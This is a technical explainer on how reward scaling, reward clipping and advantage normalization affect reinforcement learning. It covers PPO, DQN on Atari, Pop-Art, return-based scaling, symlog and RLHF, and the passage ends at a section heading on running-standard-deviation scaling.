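# Reward scaling, reward clipping and advantage normalization, from control PPO to RLHF

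## What rescaling a reward or an advantage does to learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the program so that its later actions earn more. Researchers first combined this method with large neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots, and from about 2019 they applied it to language models. The learning rule seldom uses the task's reward directly. Most code first cuts the reward off at a fixed limit (reward clipping), divides it by a measure of its usual size (reward scaling), or leaves it unchanged and standardizes the advantage, a quantity computed from it. Some of these operations only change the units, but others change which behaviour comes out best.

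### Rewards, returns and advantages

A simulated robot has to leave a building with one exit. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the exit. From the start, it can take a corridor of 2 steps or a detour of 4. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, or situation. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, so from the start it is −2 through the corridor and −4 by the detour. Many algorithms shrink later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In this example, γ is 1. The goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

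Suppose the robot takes each route half of the time. Its expected return at the start is then −3, which is the value of that state under that policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The advantage is +1 for entering the corridor and −1 for taking the detour. Any number an algorithm subtracts from a return in this way is called a baseline. In practice nobody knows V exactly, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate it.

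### From advantages to updates

Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into changes of the network's parameters θ. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in state s_t, the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely, Â_t is the estimated advantage, and N is the number of actions in the batch. The update makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. Since Â_t is a multiplier, doubling every advantage doubles the policy gradient.

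Subtracting a baseline does not bias this estimate, provided that the baseline depends on the state and not on the action. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is because the average of b(s)∇log π_θ(a | s) over the policy's own actions is zero. The probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so pushing them all up equally has no effect. Without a baseline, the robot's updates would have weights of −2 and −4, so each update would make the sampled route less likely, with a stronger push against the detour. The average update would be the same as with weights of +1 and −1, but individual samples would be much noisier.

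To estimate the advantage itself, most PPO code uses generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t - V(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The term δ_t compares the reward r_t plus the value of the next state with the value of the current state. The parameter λ sets how strongly later δ terms count. At λ = 0, the sum includes only δ_t, which keeps the noise low but carries over the critic's errors. At λ = 1, the sum becomes the full observed return minus V(s_t), which is noisy but unbiased however poor the critic is.

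PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, then uses each batch for several updates and limits how far they can go. Its clipped objective is

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Ê_t is the average over the batch, and ρ_t is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best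 result got 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same algorithm without any limit averaged −0.39.

This clipping acts on probability ratios and is unrelated to reward clipping. Multiplying the advantages by a positive factor does not affect it, because the factor can be moved outside the minimum and the two limits stay the same. Subtracting a value from the advantages can change which limit applies, because the limit depends on the advantage's sign and subtraction can make a small positive advantage negative.

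### A language-model response in the same terms

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the score that the reward model gives to each new response. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is one response. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, sets out the reward per token in the PPO version:

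$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t & \text{at the last token}\\ -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t & \text{at every other token}\end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{KL}_t = \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

R(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. The KL penalty, with coefficient β, keeps the model being trained close to π_ref.

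If a four-token answer has a score of 1.2, β is 0.1, and the four log-probability differences are 0.5, 0, −0.2 and 0.3, then the rewards are −0.05, 0, 0.02 and 1.17. The third token earns a small bonus because the new model gives it a lower probability than the old one did, though the penalty is never negative when averaged over the model's own samples. RLHF normally sets γ to 1, so the return from the first token is the sum of the rewards, 1.14. If the critic predicted 0.9 there, the first token's advantage at λ = 1 is 0.24. As Lambert notes, the critic's target here is the return after the KL deduction, so rescaling the scores also changes what the critic is trained to predict.

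### Which operations keep the ranking of policies

A task ranks policies by expected return. An operation on the rewards preserves the task unless it reorders this ranking, in which case it changes the optimization target, the quantity that the updates raise on average.

Multiplying all rewards by one positive constant is safe. With −10 per step the robot's two routes return −20 and −40, and the corridor still wins. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) states the rule as a lemma: behaviours keep their order under any positive linear transformation of their expected returns. The wording matters, since the lemma concerns returns, and adding a constant to each *reward* is not the same as adding a constant to each return. Add 2 to every reward in the robot's building:

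- Reward −1 per step: corridor −2, detour −4. The corridor is better.
- Reward +1 per step: corridor +2, detour +4. The detour is better.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point with a grid world, where shifting the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. The shift does no harm if all trajectories from a state have the same length, as in tasks that run forever or for a fixed number of steps, because it adds the same amount to each trajectory. Language-model responses vary in length, so a constant of 0.01 added at every token gives 5 points to an answer of 500 tokens and half a point to one of 50. A constant added once, to the final score, raises every response's return equally.

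*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that, in any environment, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change the optimal policy. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Apart from this "potential shaping" and positive scaling, no transformation is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the discounted sum of the added terms over T steps reduces to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because the intermediate terms cancel. The policy does not affect Φ(s_0), and γ^TΦ(s_T) vanishes as T goes to infinity if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

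This also explains why adding a constant to the reward can change which policies are favoured. Adding c at every step is shaping with the constant potential Φ = −c/(1−γ), and it adds c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) to the discounted return of an episode of length T. If the task never ends, this total is the same for every policy. If episodes can end early and c is positive, the total grows with T, which favours policies that delay the end.

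*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, in discounted tasks that never end, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other: positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing that action's expected reward. A wider set of operations preserves the best policies, since this is a weaker requirement than preserving the full ranking.

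Clipping rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose one route gives a single reward of 10 and another gives a reward of 1 three times. Their returns are 10 and 3, but after clipping to the range from −1 to 1 they are 1 and 3. Clipping to that range is harmless in some games, such as one in which every nonzero reward has the same size of at least 1, because it then only divides the rewards by a constant, but this has to be checked for each game.

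Divisors that vary from state to state fail for a similar reason. If one room gives a reward of 10 and another gives 6, and the code divides rewards by 10 in the first room and by 3 in the second, the scaled rewards are 1 and 2, so the second room now has the higher reward. A language model does not choose its prompts, but dividing by each prompt's standard deviation still changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

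A state-dependent baseline is safe, unlike a state-dependent change to the rewards, because the code subtracts the baseline from the return in the gradient formula, after adding up the rewards. The baseline therefore affects only the comparison between actions in that one state. A number subtracted from the reward in some later state becomes part of the return of every earlier action that leads there.

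### Why a common factor still matters

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant c does not change the ranking of policies, but it can determine whether a run learns or fails. The most obvious effect is on step size. Ordinary gradient ascent changes θ by the learning rate times the gradient, so rewards ten times larger act like a learning rate ten times larger.

The critic complicates this. Schulman and colleagues combine three terms into one objective when policy and critic share a network:

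$$L = L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} - c_1 L^{\mathrm{VF}} + c_2 S$$

L^VF is the critic's squared error, S is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over actions), and c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights. Once the critic's predictions have grown in proportion, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the policy term 10 times as large and the squared error 100 times as large, but leaves the entropy unchanged. Weights tuned on the old rewards therefore have to be tuned again. If the policy and critic are separate networks, c₁ no longer matters, as Schulman and colleagues note for their robotics experiments, but the critic must still learn to output numbers ten times larger.

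Some implementations set limits in absolute units, which become more restrictive as rewards grow. The critic loss in Lambert's lecture is clipped, so it stops falling once a correction moves a prediction more than a set distance from its value when the batch was collected. If that distance is 0.2, the critic can move by about 20 percent of the return per batch when returns are near 1, but only about 0.2 percent when they are near 100. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient vector whenever its length exceeds a threshold, has a similar effect because large rewards push every update over the threshold. If the policy and critic share that threshold, a huge critic gradient also shrinks the policy's part of the update.

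When the objective includes a term that competes with the reward, rescaling the reward changes the policy at which training would settle, as well as the speed of training. If the objective is reward plus α times entropy, multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by c. For a single choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0 and α = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73 percent of the time. With rewards of 10 and 0, it does so 99.995 percent of the time. The KL penalty in RLHF trades off against the score in the same way.

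### What Adam cancels

These networks are usually trained with Adam rather than plain gradient ascent. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) describes the optimizer as "invariant to diagonal rescaling of the gradients". For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of its square, and it moves the parameter by roughly the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant unrelated to PPO's ε. If every gradient grows by a factor c, so do m and √v, and the factor cancels in m/√v. Each step therefore moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's units, as *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) observes.

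*Unit Scaling* (2023) states that exact invariance requires ε to be zero and the scaling factor to be constant over all time steps. The ε hardly matters unless gradients are tiny, which can happen with very small rewards. The constant factor matters more, because code that divides by running statistics keeps changing the factor. With Adam's usual decay rates, 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v, m adapts within tens of updates while v takes thousands. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger, these decay rates imply that Adam's steps grow to about 5 times their normal size after about 17 updates and are still about a quarter too large after 1,000.

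Adam also cannot correct the balance between loss terms, because it receives only the gradient of their sum. In a shared network, each parameter's gradient adds together the terms scaled by 10, 100 and 1 in the example above, and dividing by √v rescales only their sum. Nor does Adam undo the shift in the best policy under an entropy or KL term, because an optimizer doesn't change where the optimum of its objective lies. Adam nearly removes the effect of a constant reward scale when the policy and critic use separate networks, there is no entropy or KL term, and gradient clipping is inactive. Even then, only the policy benefits, because the critic still has to reach larger targets with steps of bounded size, which takes longer.

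### Normalization and whitening

Authors use "normalize" and "whiten" loosely. Lambert describes baselines as ways to "normalize" the value estimate, although a baseline is only subtracted and involves no division. In Lambert's lecture, advantage whitening means bringing advantages to mean zero and variance one. The "normalized score" in the PPO paper of Schulman and colleagues is used to report results after training and doesn't affect learning. In statistics, whitening usually also removes correlations between variables, but a reward or an advantage is a single number, so it has no correlations to remove. The terms below distinguish operations that authors often conflate. To standardize means to subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation.

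| Term | Operation |
|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Divide rewards by a constant or a running standard deviation, without subtracting a mean |
| Reward clipping | Replace any reward outside a fixed range by the nearest end of that range |
| Score normalization | Shift and scale reward-model scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a stated set of responses |
| Reward whitening | Standardize the per-token rewards of a batch, often adding the mean back afterwards |
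| Advantage whitening | Standardize the advantages of a batch or minibatch |
| Group normalization | Standardize rewards among several responses to the same prompt |

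## Clipping rewards in Atari games, 2013 to 2023

Reward clipping entered common use with DQN (deep Q-network), DeepMind's program for learning to play Atari 2600 games from screen pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the change in game score as the reward, and kept the same architecture and hyperparameters for all seven games. A 2015 version extended this to 49 games. During training, both versions replaced every positive reward by 1 and every negative reward by −1, and left zeros unchanged. This is equivalent to clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, because Atari rewards are whole numbers. *Paper 35* (2020), which reproduces the 2015 methods text, explains that rewards were clipped because the scale of scores varies greatly between games, and that the evaluation used the unmodified games.

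### One learning rate for every game

DQN has no separate policy network. It estimates Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The size of an update depends on the learning rate and on the error y − Q(s,a), so games with larger rewards produce larger updates. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports high scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning rate that suits one of these two games is far too large or too small for the other.

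Updates to the network's lower layers grow faster than the targets, according to the analysis by van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. The last layer's weights have to grow in proportion to the targets, and the error signal passes through those weights on its way to the lower layers. The scale therefore multiplies the lower layers' updates twice, once through the error and once through the weights. Under plain gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples these updates. In Pong the rewards are −1 and +1, whereas a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. A game with targets 1,600 times larger would have lower-layer updates about 2.6 million times larger.

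DQN also clipped the error y − Q(s,a) to the same range. This limits the size of each update, but it would not have been enough with raw scores, because an estimate that had to rise from 0 to 1,600 would have risen slowly, in steps small enough for a game like Pong.

### Counting rewards instead of adding them up

Clipping can reverse which of two strategies has the higher return. If one strategy earns a single reward of 100 and another earns three rewards of 1, clipping changes their returns from 100 and 3 to 1 and 3. The order reverses for any number of small rewards from 2 to 99. When all nonzero rewards are positive, a learner trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) call this a radical change to the objective that works well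 when frequency happens to be a good proxy for the score.

Clipping leaves every reward in Pong unchanged, so the proxy is exact. It's also good in many other Atari games, where a player who keeps scoring usually ends up with a high total. It clearly fails in Bowling. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) considers a version of the game with a single throw and one reward equal to the number of pins hit. After clipping, hitting one pin is worth as much as hitting ten, so every policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. Skiing gives large negative rewards at each step, and clipping turns each into −1, so the return depends only on the number of steps. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski et al., 2021) lists both games among those that clipping can make impossible to solve.

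In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping makes a ghost worth no more than a pellet, although the game awards more points for a ghost. Schaul and colleagues plotted the total score of training episodes against the number of rewards collected, and found that the policy trained on clipped rewards could still reach higher totals than the one trained on unclipped rewards, both in Ms. Pac-Man and in Alien. A distorted objective can be so much easier to learn that the agent scores higher despite the distortion.

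### Pop-Art: normalizing the targets

The 2016 paper by van Hasselt and colleagues proposed to leave the rewards alone and normalize what the network has to predict. Their method is Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network learns a normalized prediction g(x), and the code converts it back to game points:

$$\tilde Y = \frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma\, g(x) + \mu, \qquad g(x) = w^\top u(x) + b$$

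Y is the raw target, u(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and w and b are the weights and bias of the final layer. The mean μ and standard deviation σ follow the targets through moving averages with step size β:

$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\nu_t - \mu_t^2}$$

Done naively, this causes damage. If μ moves from 0 to 5 and σ from 1 to 10, a state whose normalized prediction was 2 suddenly has a value of 10 × 2 + 5 = 25 points instead of 2, although nothing new has happened in that state. Pop-Art cancels the jump by changing the final layer at the same moment:

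$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

With w = 2, b = 0 and u = 1 in the example, the new weight is 0.2 and the new bias is −0.5. The normalized prediction becomes −0.3, and 10 × (−0.3) + 5 is again 2. One training step thus has this order:

1. Compute the target Y in game points.
2. Update μ and σ with it.
3. Correct w and b so that every prediction in game points stays the same.
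4. Take a gradient step towards the normalized target.

The statistics change before the gradient step, so even a target far outside the range seen so far causes only a limited update. The normalized target always lies within ±√((1−β)/β), or about ±100 for β = 0.0001, whatever the distribution of the rewards.

Pop-Art does not change the task, because the code converts predictions back to game points before using them in the next target. The predictions therefore still estimate the real return, and subtracting μ from a target is harmless, unlike subtracting a constant from every reward.

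A small regression test shows why the output correction matters. The network had to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but once every 1,000 samples it received 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to handle these spikes, so it learned the ordinary numbers slowly. Normalization without the correction allowed a learning rate ten times larger, but each spike shifted the predictions for all the other numbers and raised their errors. Full Pop-Art, which includes the correction, had the lowest error and could also adapt its statistics much faster.

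On Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values, on 57 games in three ways. They recorded the median length of the gradient vector in each game and looked at the range that covered 95 percent of the games:

| Training | Spread of median gradient lengths across games |
|---|---|
| Raw rewards | more than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipped rewards | almost four orders of magnitude |
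| Raw rewards with Pop-Art | less than two (roughly 1 to 20) |

Clipping thus leaves much of the variation, because it equalizes the size of individual rewards but not how often they arrive. The wide range for raw rewards also explains why the team found no learning rate that worked for all games without either remedy.

The results were more mixed for scores than for gradients. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 percent is a human player, its median advantage was 0.4 percentage points and its mean advantage was 34, so a few large gains account for most of the average. Scores rose dramatically in Centipede and Gopher, and went from below 50 percent to nearly human level in Frostbite. They were much worse in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

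In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent trained on the true reward but scored lower than the agent trained on clipped rewards. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that one reason is the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents' planning to a dozen or so seconds. Discounting already made the agents optimize for near-term points instead of the total score, and clipping happened to offset some of the harm.

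### One network for 57 games

When each game has its own network, a poor reward scale slows learning only on that game, but when one network learns all the games, the game with the largest returns dominates the updates. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, addressed this by adding Pop-Art to IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the program play and a central learner updates the network. They kept a separate mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i for each game i, and gave the critic one output per game. The policy received no game label, so it had to identify the game from the screen.

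In an actor-critic method, Pop-Art comes down to a simple change in the policy update. If n_i(s) is the normalized value prediction and v_i(s) = σ_i n_i(s) + μ_i is the same prediction in game points, then

$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s) = \frac{G - v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where G is the observed return. The mean cancels, and what remains is the ordinary advantage divided by that game's standard deviation. Within one game this is a positive factor. Between games it changes how much each one counts in the shared network, and here that was the purpose. In the unclipped runs the statistics differed enormously, with a mean above 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never above 15 in Bowling.

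The text of the paper gives a median score of 110 percent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 percent without clipping. The results table has slightly different numbers, depending on how the test episodes begin:

| Agent | Clipped, random starts | Unclipped, random starts | Clipped, human starts | Unclipped, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% | 28.5% | 1.0% |
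| PopArt-IMPALA | 110.7% | 107.0% | 101.5% | 93.7% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the network learned nothing in at least half of the games. The team tuned the learning rate and several other settings automatically during training, with 24 runs in parallel, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the failure. No single rate can suit returns of such different sizes in one network. Pop-Art's gain also did not come from the extra critic outputs, because a version with those outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

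Clipping and Pop-Art worked best together in this experiment. Pop-Art without clipping scored slightly lower in both kinds of test. Even after clipping, a game with frequent rewards produces larger returns than one with rare rewards, and Pop-Art corrects that difference.

### Where clipping kept its lead

The 2019 paper *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared Pop-Art with clipping directly. Hessel and colleagues used A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, and trained a separate agent for each of 57 games with 8 random seeds. Raw rewards gave very poor results, even though the agent used gradient clipping and RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales gradients much as Adam does. Pop-Art did much better than raw rewards, and clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art. In some games, such as Centipede, Pop-Art did better than clipping because the clipped agent got stuck in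 a poor strategy.

If clipping helped only by controlling the size of updates, Pop-Art should have matched it. "Learning values across many orders of magnitude" infers that maximizing the frequency of rewards is itself useful in many Atari games. It also notes that changing the distribution of rewards affects exploration and risk-taking, and leaves open which of these effects matters.

The same paper tested its agents on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. An agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive components did much better than one with the usual Atari settings. This is weak evidence against clipping, because rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 changes nothing. The two agents also differed in their discount factors, action repeats and processing of observations.

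### Squashing the values instead of the rewards

Pohlen and colleagues took a different approach, which keeps the rewards as they are and compresses the values that the network learns. The Bellman operator is the rule that builds the target from a reward and the next state's value. Their transformed version uses the target

$$y = h\!\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}\!\left(\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)\right), \qquad h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

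with ε = 0.01. The code takes the compressed estimate for the next state, expands it to game points with h⁻¹, adds the real reward, and compresses the sum again. The small linear term keeps the inverse from becoming too steep. For the two strategies above, h(100) is about 10.05 and h(3) is 1.03. The gap shrinks from 33 to 1 to about 10 to 1, but the larger return still wins.

In a deterministic environment, h provably leaves the best policy unchanged, because it is strictly increasing and so preserves the order of returns. This guarantee does not hold when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always yields 36 points and another yields 100 points half of the time and otherwise nothing. The second action averages 50 points, but its average compressed value is 5.03, compared with 5.44 for the first, so a learner using h would choose the first. Squashing therefore makes the learner cautious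 about gains, which changes the optimization target, though less severely than clipping does.

It is also uncertain whether learning converges in random environments. The proof for that case requires a discount factor below 1/(L·L′), where L and L′ are upper bounds on the slopes of h and its inverse. With L = 0.51 and L′ = 100, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.02, but the agent used 0.999. Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover their setting.

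The full agent beat an average human in 40 of 42 games with one set of hyperparameters. In Bowling, the version with the standard network scored 216, against 161 for an average human. Much of this success may have other causes, since the agent also learned from human demonstrations and used an extra loss term for stability. To check, the team removed the components one at a time on six games. Without squashing, training remained stable but the scores were significantly worse.

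They also replaced squashing with Pop-Art in the same agent, and Pop-Art did significantly worse overall, though it learned in some games. They suggest that the demonstrations put highly rewarding states into the training batches from the start, so large updates could reach the network before the moving averages had adapted. If so, the result reflects this mixture of data more than a general weakness of Pop-Art. The comparison also covered only 40-hour runs.

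### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues looked for a scale factor that needs no tuning and no access to the network's last layer. They divide the temporal-difference error δ, the same term that generalized advantage estimation adds up, by a single number σ:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}[R] + \mathrm{Var}[\gamma]\,\mathrm{E}[G^2]$$

R is the reward and G the return. The discount γ has a variance because the code sets it to 0 at the last step of an episode and to a constant elsewhere. The formula approximates the variance of δ early in training, when the value estimates are still poor. The derivation expands that variance, treats rewards, values and discounts as roughly independent, replaces values with returns, and drops the terms that are usually small.

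The second term handles cases in which the rewards alone are misleading. In an episode of 100 steps with a reward of −1 at each step and no discounting, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0, so dividing by it is impossible. The critic still has to learn the returns, which run from −1 to −100. Here Var[γ] is 0.0099 and E[G²] is about 3,384, which gives σ ≈ 5.8.

Return-based scaling computes its statistics over all the data since the start of training, whereas Pop-Art follows recent data. In Asterix, the six-digit score counter resets at 1,000,000, which produces a single reward of −1,000,000. In the experiment by Schaul and colleagues, the scale in Pop-Art jumped after such resets and performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable. Using all the data creates a risk when the first large reward arrives, so the code also computes σ on the current batch and uses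 the larger of the two values.

They tested the method on 57 games with R2D2, a value-based agent with a recurrent network, and trained on one billion frames with one seed per game. Scaling brought all the losses into a narrow range but did not meaningfully change the scores. The unscaled agent already used Adam, which had corrected for most of the differences in scale. With plain gradient descent, the scores stayed near random play at every learning rate they tried.

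This seems to conflict with the A2C experiments, where training on raw rewards failed despite RMSProp. A plausible explanation is that A2C's loss combines policy, critic and entropy terms, and optimizers like RMSProp cannot correct the balance between them. The R2D2 agent had only one loss to minimize.

Scaling helped a great deal once the network had several losses. In a second setup, R2D2 had ten output heads, one for each combination of five discount factors and clipped or raw rewards. A selection rule chose the head that earned the most actual game points. Return-based scaling scored far above the unscaled version. Pop-Art came close to return-based scaling on some measures but fell far behind on the median, though the team used Pop-Art's default settings without tuning them.

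Among the single-head agents, reward clipping performed best in aggregate, ahead of return-based scaling, Pop-Art and squashed values. It probably contributed to the ten-head agent's result too, since half of that agent's heads learned from clipped rewards. Schaul and colleagues attribute a good part of the improvement to the agent being free to follow those heads where they led to higher scores.

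### Symlog and the test in PPO

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied it to more than 150 tasks with fixed hyperparameters, and so needed predictions that work at any scale. They compress large numbers with a function called symlog, and symexp reverses it:

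$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \mathrm{symexp}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\left(e^{|x|}-1\right)$$

Near zero, symlog leaves numbers almost unchanged. For large numbers it compresses much more strongly than Pohlen and colleagues' h, whose linear term takes over above about 10,000:

| Return | h(return) | symlog(return) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 4.62 |
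| 10,000 | 199 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,999 | 13.82 |

The argument for a fixed function is that each alternative has a drawback. According to Hafner and colleagues, squared errors on large targets can make training diverge, while losses that grow only linearly make it stagnate. Normalizing with running statistics keeps changing the network's targets. Symlog needs no statistics and clips nothing, and the network's weights don't have to be corrected when a new extreme value appears.

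Sullivan and colleagues tested whether this carries over to PPO. They added five of DreamerV3's techniques to a well-tested PPO implementation: symlog, twohot encoding (the critic spreads its prediction over a row of fixed bins), a penalty that keeps the critic near its own moving average, percentile scaling of advantages, and a 1 percent share of random actions. They ran it on 57 Atari games with 3 seeds, with and without reward clipping.

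In this version of symlog, the critic learns to predict the compressed return, and the code expands the prediction before computing advantages. The rewards stay in game points, so the policy still trains on the real score. But the critic's predictions are biased when returns are noisy. If a state leads to 0 or 100 points with equal probability, the average of the compressed returns is 2.31, which expands to about 9 points instead of 50. With λ = 0.95, as in these runs, part of that error carries over into the advantages.

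With reward clipping, which was designed for the Atari benchmark in 2013, PPO performed about equally well with and without the full set of five newer techniques. Without clipping, ordinary PPO did far worse. Adding the full set recovered most of the loss, but the result was still slightly worse than ordinary PPO with clipping.

Symlog accounted for most of the recovery. Adding it alone to unclipped PPO greatly improved the scores, and it was the only technique whose removal from the full set hurt performance on Atari. Twohot encoding seemed harmful throughout, possibly because every game had to use the same range of bins.

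These runs clipped the critic loss and capped the gradient norm at 0.5. Both limits are set in absolute units, which may partly explain why ordinary PPO had trouble with raw scores. No experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

Sullivan and colleagues also ran experiments on 35 simulated control tasks whose returns always lie between 0 and 1,000. Adding any one of the techniques to PPO made little difference or slightly lowered the scores, and symlog was among those that lowered them. But removing symlog from the full set also seemed to lower the scores, so its effect on these tasks depends on what else is in the algorithm.

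## Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation in simulated robotics, 2017 to 2020

Clipping every reward to −1, 0 or 1, as DQN did in Atari games, would ruin most tasks in simulated robotics. A robot learning to walk usually receives a reward at every step, and the size of that reward reflects how well it is moving. But reward scales differ greatly between tasks. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPO reached a total reward of about 2,000 in Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, and about 97,000 in HumanoidStandup, where a humanoid gets up from the floor. Both tasks run in MuJoCo, the standard physics simulator for this work. To handle these differences, OpenAI Baselines, a code library published in 2017, divided each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns.

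### The procedure, line by line

The scaling code sits between the simulator and the learner. Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, from a fork of OpenAI's library, performs these operations after each step:

1. Multiply the rolling sum R by γ and add the new reward.
2. Add the new value of R to a running mean and variance, which give equal weight to every step since training began.
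3. Divide the reward by the square root of that variance.
4. Clip the result to the range from −10 to 10.
5. If the episode has ended, set R to 0, but keep the mean and variance.

In symbols, the learner receives

$$\tilde r_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_t)+10^{-8}}},\,-10,\,10\right), \qquad R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$$

The small constant prevents division by zero. The clipping range is adjustable, and *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives ±5 and ±10 as the usual choices. Some descriptions have the code dividing by the variance, which would not work as intended. If all rewards grow by a factor of 10, the standard deviation also grows by a factor of 10, so dividing by it leaves the scaled rewards unchanged. The variance grows by a factor of 100, so dividing by it would make the scaled rewards ten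 times smaller.

### Why the spread of returns, and why no mean

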